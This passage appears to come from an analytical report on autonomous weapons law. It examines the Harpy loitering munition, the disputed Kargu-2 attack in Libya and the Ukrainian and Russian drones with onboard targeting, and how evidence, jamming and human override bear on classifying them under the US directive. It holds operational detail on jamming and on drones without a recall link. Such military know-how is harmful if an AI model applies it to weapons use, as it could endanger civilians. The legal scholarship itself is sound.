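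For Harpy, people do the legal work in advance by deciding that active hostile radars are military objectives, building the library of radar signals and setting how close a match must be. The munition then gathers signals, compares them with the library and selects one radar. Sari concludes that the crew cannot finish verifying the target at launch, because no particular radar has been selected yet, and that the machine has to do the rest.

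This is an easier case than most because air-defence radars emit distinctive signals and few civilians own one. Sari's summary of the paper, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), compares Harpy with the Spice-250, an Israeli guided weapon that can match camera images to learned types of target. Image matching relies on visible features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so it might mistake a civilian truck with a similar outline for a target. Harpy can also make mistakes. For example, if both armies use the same model of radar, a friendly one in the area would also match.

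The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, takes a stricter view. It holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful and that, with an autonomous weapon, they must do so when they activate it. At that point they must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight. Sari objects that this cannot work because nobody can classify a target the weapon has not yet found. Taken strictly, the rule would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

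Sari's objection is less damaging for Harpy if the crew sends it over empty desert and the munition's library holds only air-defence radars. The crew can then reasonably judge that any strike would be lawful without knowing which radar the munition will hit. The same judgment would be reckless over a city. The ICRC's approach therefore works best under the strict limits on targets, area and time that the ICRC recommends.

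Verification would not protect the hospital in the earlier example, because the radar beside it is still a military objective. The relevant rule is proportionality, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari argues that nobody can fully assess proportionality before the weapon has found its target. Sari considers having the weapon hand the decision back to an operator, make the assessment itself, or break off any attack whose proportionality it cannot assess.

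Sari dismisses handing the decision back as "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. That seems too strong, since IAI sells Harop and offers the Mini Harpy with this kind of control. The delay may be unacceptable against a radar that transmits for only a few seconds, but it matters much less against a supply depot. Sari acknowledges that machines cannot yet be trusted with the second option. The third would require Harpy to detect civilians or civilian buildings, which its radio receiver cannot do. Harpy's crew therefore has to exclude the hospital when it draws the search area, which it can do only if it knows the hospital is there.

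### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack, even one already under way, if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

A munition that cannot be recalled seems to conflict with this duty. If a surveillance aircraft reports an hour after launch that refugees have gathered around the only matching radar in the area, the commander knows that an attack would probably be unlawful but cannot prevent it. On this argument, she broke the law when she chose Harpy, because she gave up the power to cancel the attack before she could know whether she would need it. The long flight makes the problem worse, because a lot can change in nine hours.

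Defenders of such weapons reply that the law cannot require the impossible. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical ability to do so. If a weapon were unlawful just because nobody could recall it, artillery shells and most unguided bombs would be unlawful too, yet armies fire shells lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher argue more generally that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only when used in a way that broke the law.

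On this view, the commander can meet the duty in advance by making the facts unlikely to change. She could choose an area without towns that scouts have just surveyed, limit the library to one type of radar and restrict the flight to twenty minutes. Harpy's automatic abort would help little, because it responds to a lost signal, not to the refugees.

The comparison with artillery weakens as the flight gets longer. A shell usually lands where it was aimed within a minute or two, while Harpy may attack hours after launch at a place nobody chose. The ICRC also maintains that advance instructions are not enough by themselves, and that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. This information is of little use if the commander cannot act on it.

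Whether the commander has a duty to cancel an attack depends largely on when one judges feasibility. Once Harpy is in the air, cancelling the attack is impossible, so on the British reading she has no duty to do it. Before launch, she may have had a choice of weapons, and Article 57 separately requires all feasible precautions in choosing them. If a Harop was ready nearby and could have done the same job, it is hard to accept that keeping the power to cancel was not feasible. If feasibility were judged only after launch, an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched.

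Harop is not always a substitute. Its operator has to find the radar on video, which may be difficult in bad weather or if the enemy has hidden it well. The abort order also needs a working link, and Schmitt and Thurnher note that weapons tied to an operator are vulnerable to jamming. In a heavily jammed area, the commander may have to choose between Harpy and no attack. Harpy could still be lawful for a short flight over empty desert, but a commander who cannot rule out a hospital in the search area should not launch it.

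## Kargu-2 in Libya: what is known about a reported autonomous attack

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera. In 2021 many news outlets reported that a Kargu-2 in Libya might have been the first autonomous drone to kill someone. The claim rests mainly on two sentences in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), in which UN-appointed experts described violations of the arms embargo.

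### What the UN panel wrote

Forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli in April 2019. The UN-recognised Government of National Accord held the city with Turkish help, and its prime minister announced an offensive on 27 March 2020. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, drones then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and to other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems were programmed so that they could attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and described this as, in effect, a "fire, forget and find" capability.

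The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone hit which target. According to the sentence about connectivity, the drones didn't need a link, but they may still have had one. That sentence is also consistent with two very different attacks. In one, an operator marks a lorry on her screen and the drone finishes its dive after the link fails. In the other, the crew sends the drone to search an area and attack whatever matches a stored description.

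The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looked for its own targets, because a fire-and-forget missile normally follows a target that somebody has already chosen. This is the best evidence in the passage that the drones selected targets, but it is one word in a summary phrase, with no technical detail to support it.

The panel did not give a date or place for any Kargu-2 attack, say how many drones were used or describe what they hit. It also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph refer to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems that drones were destroying, though an article in The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. The systems' crews may well have died too, but the panel did not mention them or separate the losses by type of drone.

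News reports usually date the attack to March 2020, but that is only when the offensive began. In its list of embargo violations, the panel gave 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s to Libya. The drones could have arrived earlier, and The Independent reported that they may have been operational since January.

A single footnote covers the panel's whole six-paragraph account of how the war changed. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but doesn't show which of them supplied the claim about programming. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic, part of a set that documents illegal transfers.

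The panel said it relied on corroborated evidence, and there is no particular reason to think it made the claim carelessly. But the pandemic restricted its travel, and the contact person for Haftar's army never answered its letters. The panel's task was to establish who had supplied weapons to Libya. Turkey broke the embargo by sending Kargu-2s, whether or not the crews used them in autonomous mode, so the panel had little need to prove that they did.

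### STM's description and the Turkish denials

STM's advertising supports the idea that the drone could choose a target. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, reprints the article from The Verge, which quotes the company's product description. In that description, STM says the Kargu-2 has "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and lists vehicles and people among its targets. The Independent, citing STM, reported that the drone uses machine learning to "select and engage targets" and that 20 of them can work together as a swarm.

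After the news coverage, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks by itself. According to the EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said that the drone uses autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. By his account, a person selects the target, which would make the Kargu-2 semi-autonomous under the US directive.

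İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the UN account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey could technically field a drone that attacks autonomously, whereas Güleryüz had said of autonomous technology that "we are not there yet". Demir also said that Turkish forces never attack a target they cannot identify with complete certainty, and that a human controls the drone's flight to the target.

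The denials and the advertising both come from people with something to gain. STM wanted to sell an advanced weapon without appearing to sell an unlawful or reckless one. The denials also describe only in general terms how the drone works and how Turkish forces operate. Neither man is reported to have released records from Libya, where crews may have used the drone in ways the company did not intend.

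### How analysts read the evidence

Zachary Kallenborn, an American weapons researcher whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the passage, thought it "heavily implies" that drones with machine learning took part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any casualties to one drone.

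The two men disagreed less about the facts than these comments suggest. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that the drone was capable of being used autonomously against people, but that nobody knew whether the crews had done so. He thought the only real question was whether an operator had chosen to use the autonomous mode.

Other analysts doubted that the event would be a first even if the panel was right. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cites Ulrike Franke, a specialist in military drones, who noted that loitering munitions were not new. The Harpy, for example, was decades old. The possible novelty in Libya was that the drone may have used machine learning on camera images to choose people or vehicles.

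*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), judged it "impossible to say" whether the attack was autonomous. It suggested that the drones could probably recognise moving objects but not set priorities, plan complex tactics or make legal judgements, and were therefore "probably not quite killer robots". That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of an autonomous weapon. The US directive, for example, does not require such a weapon to plan tactics or understand the law.

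The commentary's other, more important possibility is that the Kargu-2 only locked on to and tracked objects in its video, which would make it resemble a homing missile. Whether it selected its target would then depend on who or what chose the object it locked on to, which the panel did not explain.

### How the report became a story about a first killing

News outlets strengthened the passage's claim with small changes. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) stated as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, before adding "if confirmed". It also cut "remotely" from the panel's phrase, leaving "hunted down and ... engaged". Readers needed that word because, although it may only mean "from a distance", it can also suggest that a person was in control.

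A story from the technology site CNET, as reproduced in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, changed the quotation more. It left out the unmanned combat aircraft and the word "or", so autonomous weapons appeared to have carried out all the attacks. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the phrase "autonomous mode" to the UN experts, although it does not appear in their passage on the Kargu-2.

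Military Africa (2021) went further and reported that the drone had killed one of Haftar's soldiers without anyone instructing it to. WRVO (2021) and Connecticut Public (2021), two American public radio stations, both carried a story noting that the UN report did not explicitly say the weapon had killed anyone, but Connecticut Public's headline referred to the "first battlefield killing". Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) also noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone died.

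About a year later, Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* repeated the claim that a Kargu-2 had attacked a soldier without an order. It also cited Güleryüz as saying that at least 20 countries were interested in buying the drone. The article's source for the attack was another website that claimed to quote the UN document. Nearly all the articles about the attack go back to the same passage, so their number doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

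As of late 2026, no later public finding appears to have settled the matter. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still records the attack as an allegation.

### Why outsiders can't tell which mode the crew used

A soldier who sees a Kargu-2 dive at a lorry cannot tell whether a remote operator or the drone's software chose the target. Kallenborn told The Verge that the drone looks exactly the same in either case, because autonomy is a matter of programming.

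Wreckage would provide only limited evidence of whether the drone attacked autonomously. Investigators might identify the camera and processor, and if the memory survived the explosion they might recover some of the software. They could then learn that the drone had a search mode but still not know whether the crew had switched it on. UNIDIR's commentary warned that even examining a weapon's insides would not always show what it could do.

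Radio recordings are also ambiguous. A video signal from the drone shows that an operator could have been watching, but not that she chose the target. If there was no signal at the end, nobody was in control by then, but the operator may have marked the target before the link dropped. An investigator would need to combine several records.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
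|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the drone could search for and attack a target by itself | Whether the crew used that mode |
| Mission file from before launch | The area, target types and mode that the crew chose | Whether an operator took over in flight |
| Link data | When video and commands were getting through | Whether the operator used the link to choose the target |
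| Flight log | When the software found the target, and what commands came before the dive | What the operator knew about the target |
| Operator's video and testimony | What she saw and why she acted | Whether her memory is accurate |
| Evidence from the site | What the drone hit and whom it hurt | Which mode the crew used |

The order of events matters most in deciding whether the drone or its operator selected the target. Suppose a log records that the operator's link to the drone failed at 14:02:10, that the software first detected a lorry at 14:02:40 and that the dive began five seconds later. If the clocks are accurate, the operator could not have selected that lorry, so the drone did. If the log instead records that the operator marked the lorry at 14:02:00, the drone only finished an attack that the operator had begun.

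If such records from Libya still exist, the Turkish or Libyan forces that flew the drones probably hold them, and STM may too. None of them has an obvious reason to publish evidence of an autonomous attack. They have not published records showing an operator in control either, but this proves little because armed forces seldom release such data about any weapon.

### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

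In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), law professor Hitoshi Nasu called the debate about a first death misguided. He thought it more important to ask whether the crews could use the drone lawfully. In his view, the law does not require a human to judge each strike at the moment it happens. He thought a commander could comply by sending the drone only to places where she expects no civilians, after taking every feasible precaution to make sure none are there.

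Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but even where no civilians are present, the law forbids attacks on anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Nasu noted that a drone might detect that a soldier has dropped his rifle, yet fail to recognise one who is unconscious or has internal injuries. Knowingly using a drone that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter (to leave no survivors), which is a serious violation.

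The mode therefore matters even on Nasu's view. If an operator was watching and could cancel the strike, as Güleryüz said, she had some chance to notice someone raising their hands. If the drone was searching without a link, the outcome depended entirely on the software and the limits the crew had set. Nobody outside knows what those limits were, so the UN passage can't establish whether the attacks were lawful.

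### Capability or use

The Libyan case shows why a drone can belong to two classes at once, because a class can depend on what the aircraft can do or on how its crew used it that day. The table applies the US terms to three versions of the attack on the lorry, all consistent with the public evidence.

| What happened | Class by capability | Class by use that day |
|---|---|---|
| The drone had a search mode, but an operator marked the lorry | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
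| The drone had a search mode and found the lorry itself | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The drone had no search mode, and an operator marked the lorry before the link failed | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |

The US definition depends on what a weapon can do, as does the wording that government experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026. If the Kargu-2 had a search mode in 2020, it was therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition, even if its crews never switched that mode on in Libya. STM's description and Demir's remark make it fairly likely that the Kargu-2 had such a mode, but neither proves that the drones sent to Libya did.

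Classifying drones by capability suits rules about buying and exporting weapons, because officials can test a drone before anyone uses it. It is less useful for judging a particular attack, because one commander may keep an operator in control while another lets an identical drone search for targets. Classifying by use captures that difference, but an army could switch to the search mode for one flight and deny it afterwards.

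In an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to cover both by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly. Such a ban would cover a weapon built to attack people even if it had only ever attacked vehicles, and a weapon built to attack vehicles if its crew used it to attack people. But investigators would still have to prove either the design or the use, and the records they need would be just as hard to get. The same difficulty arises with later drones, including those with onboard targeting in Ukraine.

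The Kargu's capabilities can also change while its name stays the same. STM has since fitted a Kargu with a seeker that detects radio signals and has tested it against FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed. Güleryüz described this version as fully autonomous. His description is not evidence about the drones in Libya, which may have had different sensors and software. Anyone who classifies a Kargu by capability therefore has to specify its version and software.

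## Drones with onboard targeting in Ukraine

Outsiders know much more about the drones in Ukraine than about the Kargu-2 in Libya. Reporters have watched test flights, soldiers have given interviews, and Ukrainian specialists have examined captured Russian aircraft. A person picks the target for most of the drones with onboard targeting, but evidence has grown since 2025 that some find their own targets.

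### How jamming moves decisions onto the aircraft

An FPV drone is usually lost if its radio link to the pilot fails, so both armies jam each other's links by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, described the effects in a March 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

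Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. The pilot marks a target while the drone is still outside the jammed area, and onboard software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. But the pilot needs the same link to call off the attack, so jamming can remove the human override without stopping the drone.

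Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second, its pilot locks on to a lorry from 500 metres away, and a jammer covers the last 300 metres. The drone needs 20 seconds to reach the lorry, but the pilot has a link for only the first eight. Bondar's interviewees reported signal delays of two to three seconds. If the video arrives two seconds late, the pilot cannot respond to anything that happens more than six seconds after the lock.

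The override in this example is impractical rather than excluded, because the pilot can stop the drone until jamming blocks the control signal. But if the army knows that most of its valuable targets have jammers, it knows before launch that the pilot will probably lose control near the end of the flight. It can then take the same precautions as with a weapon that nobody can recall, such as forbidding pilots to lock onto a vehicle that is about to enter a village.

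An army can keep the human override despite radio jamming if it uses drones that trail an optical fibre, as some do, because a radio jammer cannot block the fibre. The cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance, according to CSIS's 2026 report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

### A person picks the target and software tracks it

TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over flying a drone for about the last 500 metres to its target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv. The pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company's head of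 testing told the reporter that humans select the target, which was consistent with the demonstration.

Another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, works similarly, and manufacturers told CSIS that it was one of the most widely used. The pilot finds the target on the video and activates the lock, after which the drone needs no further input. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. VGI-9 also has a simpler mode for jamming, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone and the pilot can steer again. This mode is automated, and the pilot still chooses the target.

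Russia has fitted basic terminal guidance to the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. An operator locks on to a target, and the drone continues its attack if the signal fails. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising what kind of object it is. CSIS reports that all mass-produced versions have such functions and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

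It is less clear how much the Lancet does by itself. One operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature that "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet strike on a fast-moving target told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

TFL-1, VGI-9 and the Molniya are semi-autonomous under the US directive when a person selects the specific target, such as a particular tank. They remain semi-autonomous if the drone then loses its link to the operator.

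These drones are still a small share of the total, but the share appears to be growing. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. By July 2026, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), Ukrainian factories were fitting TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Kakissis (2026) reports in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* that The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said Ukraine would produce over seven million FPV drones that year. Even 50,000 modules a month would equip fewer than one in ten of those FPV drones.

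### Software proposes targets and a person confirms

Some software also finds possible targets. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells an add-on that lets attack drones mark soldiers, civilian cars, lorries, artillery and tanks in the camera image. According to CSIS, the add-on detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. Across the industry, the average recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

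If a person must confirm each target, a drone with this software is semi-autonomous under the US directive. Bondar found in 2025 that people still made the engagement decisions. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, likewise concluded in 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

If jamming cuts the link before the operator confirms a target, the drone should not attack. Once the operator has confirmed it, the drone can finish the attack without the link. An army that expects jamming therefore has a reason to ask for confirmation early, when the drone is farther from the target and the operator can see less.

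Many FPV drones send low-resolution analogue video, and both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks. When the target is a kilometre away, the operator may see only a few pixels with a box around them. If she approves the target because the software labelled it a tank, she has formally selected it but added little judgment of her own. This is the automation bias that the earlier experiments measured.

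Military targets are harder for a drone to identify when they are civilian vehicles rather than tanks. Calibre Defence, a defence news site, notes that armoured vehicles and howitzers look different from almost anything else a drone is likely to see. But soldiers on both sides also travel to and from the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly recognise as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. Even software that labels every car correctly therefore can't settle the most important question, which is whether the car is a military target. An operator may know who is inside from other drones or intelligence, which is a good reason to require the operator's confirmation.

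A confirmation step is also easy to remove. ZIR System wants to develop drones that fly, find targets and attack independently. CSIS reports that ZIR's software can carry out a mission to locate and destroy targets within a set zone without communication. A drone flying such a mission would be autonomous under the US directive.

### Software searches an area and attacks

The clearest candidate for an autonomous weapon in this war is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first spotted it at an event in Russia in September 2024 and published details of it on 9 June 2025. The directorate said the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence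 details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step "if these reports are true".

V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. On this evidence, CSIS concluded in 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". In an earlier interview about her 2025 report, GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar had said that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

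Without a modem, the V2U cannot receive an order to stop, so a human cannot override it. The missing modem is weaker evidence that the drone selects its own targets, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates may also lack a receiver and does not select targets. The evidence for target selection comes from the image-recognition software that Ukrainian analysts reportedly found on board and from how the drones behaved. Together these make it likely that the later version is autonomous under the US directive. It would also meet the 2015 Dutch definition, because nobody can stop the attack.

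The earlier version is harder to classify. According to Calibre Defence, Ukrainian intelligence indicated that a pilot could also fly the V2U as an FPV drone. If so, a V2U with a modem could operate autonomously, but a person may have chosen the targets it attacked.

It is unclear whether software alone directed the V2U's best-known attack. CSIS describes a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. If software alone made that decision, the drones both selected their targets and changed their mission to attack people nobody had planned to attack. But the case predates the earliest reported interceptions of V2Us without modems, so these drones may have had modems that let an operator see the vehicles and redirect the group. The drones' flight paths alone would not rule this out.

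OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects press reports from September 2025 that V2U drones injured people at a market. It categorizes news stories and does not investigate attacks, so it adds little independent evidence about whether a person or the drones chose the market as a target.

Ukraine may have similar weapons. Its Hornet drones can identify and track targets after flying to a designated area, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards an area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". His description suggests an autonomous search and attack, but it would also fit a system in which operators confirm what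 each drone finds.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone that could select targets without contact with a pilot in strikes on Crimea, though it was not in mass production, according to McAuliffe's September 2026 commentary *Lethal algorithms*. McAuliffe is more doubtful about reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, because other accounts describe their flights as pre-programmed.

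Small differences in how an attack is described can change how the drone is classified. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. By McAuliffe's account, operators picked the general target area and software "selected the final strike point", which she calls partial autonomy. Under the US directive, the drone was semi-autonomous in that attack if the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose which part of it to hit. If they chose only a district and the software found the station, the drone was autonomous because the software selected the target.

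### Groups of drones

A true swarm coordinates itself, though people often use the word for many drones flying at once. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had tried true swarms only in small experiments. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms in which one large drone directs up to ten smaller ones, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded them.

The V2U comes closest to autonomy. Ukrainian observers describe six or seven flying in formation, then taking evasive action and regrouping when air defences destroy one. The drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings, though CSIS infers this from photographs and cannot confirm it. If the inference is right, the group can coordinate without radio signals that an enemy could jam, and the version without a modem has no channel through which its own side could stop an attack.

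### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely repeated figures, from Bondar's 2025 report, are a success rate of about 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. These are estimates from people who fly, buy or sell the drones, not results from a controlled trial.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, summary | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officers and manufacturers |
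| Front-line operators, in the CSIS report | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Interviews |
| The Fourth Law | No figure | Two to four times as effective | The maker's press release |
| Soldiers who tried TFL-1 | No figure | 10 hits in 10 launches | First test launches |

The CSIS report says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own figures, a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, imply an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. Skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so for them a rate of 70–80% is an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Part of the benefit therefore comes from letting less experienced soldiers fly as well as experts, and an army that gives the modules to its best pilots should expect a smaller gain.

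CSIS also reports that an attack now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This may not be separate confirmation, because the drone counts could come from the same estimates as the success rates. An army needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a success rate of 12%, and one or two at 75%.

The Fourth Law's claim of a two- to fourfold improvement comes from a press release reported in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025). Defence Matters, a European defence news site, noted that nobody had published independent test data. The figure of ten hits in ten launches comes from a Le Monde report relayed by the news agency RBC-Ukraine. This result is encouraging, but a system that hits three times out of four would still score ten out of ten in about 6% of such tests. Soldiers trying a new module may also choose easier targets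 than they would meet in battle.

No better measurement seems to have replaced these figures. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited the 2025 CSIS rates in April 2026. Guidance very likely helps, since it removes known causes of failure and both armies keep buying it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

The figures also don't show whether guided drones are safer for civilians. They count successful strikes, and CSIS notes that crews expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point. None of the sources separates failed drones that crashed in a field from those that hit the wrong car.

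### Whether the human's choice survives the lock

The argument for classing a locked-on drone as semi-autonomous is that a person has already made the decision that matters, which is what to attack. The operator saw a particular lorry, judged it a lawful target and marked it. The software then steers the drone but doesn't choose between lorries. Armies have fired homing missiles on the same basis for decades. A defender of this view could add that operators have imperfect control over drones without such guidance. If only one or two in ten of those drones succeed, the rest may come down with their warheads in places nobody chose.

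Software that tracks a target by its image may switch from the lorry the pilot chose to another vehicle. Suppose the lorry drives behind a barn and an ambulance comes out on the other side. Software that looks for a moving object with strong contrast, as the Molniya's does, may then follow the ambulance. Better recognition would help in this case, but not if the second vehicle were another lorry of the same model. If the link to the pilot has already failed, the pilot cannot correct the mistake and may not know about it.

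A drone with a locked target could still drift to an ambulance. This is a serious objection to relying on the lock for safety, but it doesn't necessarily change the drone's class. Under Lundgren and Wood's condition about proper functioning, the drift is a malfunction and the drone keeps its class.

A drone that loses its lock on a lorry could abort, continue to where the lorry should be, or search for the best match in view. If it searches for the original lorry, it is still pursuing the target the pilot chose. But if it is designed to accept any lorry, it selects a new target itself and is autonomous under the US directive, even though a person picked the first one. Until 2023, the directive included a rule on failed communications that was aimed at this kind of target replacement.

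Some experts expect drones to search for targets after losing contact. One, quoted in UNN's September 2026 article *Without GPS and constant communication*, described an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. He also warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

| What the software does | Example | Class under the US directive | If the link fails |
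|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the object a person marked | TFL-1 | Semi-autonomous | The attack continues and nobody can stop it |
| Proposes targets for a person to confirm | ZIR, if it waits for confirmation | Semi-autonomous | It should attack only a target she has confirmed |
| Replaces a lost target with any match | A possible setting for a locked drone | Autonomous | It may attack something nobody has seen |
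| Searches an area and attacks a match | V2U without a modem, as Ukraine describes it | Autonomous | It has no link to lose |

Buyers could ask makers to test a drone with its link switched off and show what it does when the target disappears behind an obstacle. An automatic abort would protect the ambulance but would also stop some attacks that would have succeeded. Nobody has published how often a lock fails or shifts to another object, so it is unknown how many successful attacks would be lost.

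### What Ukraine and Russia say about human control

Ukrainian defence ministry guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final part of the attack, according to McAuliffe. A pilot who marks a lorry for TFL-1 meets that requirement, even if the link then fails. In Fedorov's account of the Crimea strikes, drones selected targets with no contact with their pilots, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines unless the ministry allowed an exception.

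Ukraine also had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote her report. Ukrainian soldiers and companies often call any drone with a navigation or targeting aid "autonomous". In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used a more precise term, "task-level autonomy", for functions such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance.

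Russia's standard is looser. McAuliffe writes that it defines human control as the ability to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it, and does not require a person to verify each target. Because either ability is enough, a V2U without a modem could count as under human control if its crew had chosen the search area. Britain's 2017 doctrine treated the settings of its Phalanx gun in much the same way, but a gun that fires at incoming missiles near a ship is much less likely to meet a civilian than a drone searching a town. A Russian draft law on AI from March 2026 would not tighten the standard because, according to CSIS, it exempts defence.

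Pressure to loosen the Ukrainian rule comes partly from industry. Azhnyuk, who has a commercial interest in the argument, told NPR that if Russia uses AI to make decisions in an attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds while people take minutes or longer. This argument is strongest for interceptors, as it is for other air defences. A drone hunting lorries far behind the front usually has time for a human decision but lacks a link to its operator.

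Neither country's claims are easy to check. Proving which mode a crew used is difficult for the same reasons as in Libya, and most information about each side's drones comes from its enemy. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless. A pro-war Russian channel has said that Ukrainian drones home in on soldiers' faces and body heat, a claim that Litnarovych, writing for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, described as unverified.

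Captured drones give investigators more evidence than they had in Libya. A neutral laboratory could check the wreckage of a V2U for a modem, although CSIS relied on Ukrainian analysis and interviews. Compliance with Ukraine's rule is much harder to verify, because an inspector would need the crew's records to learn whether anyone had confirmed the lorry as a target before a Hornet hit it.

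## Combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

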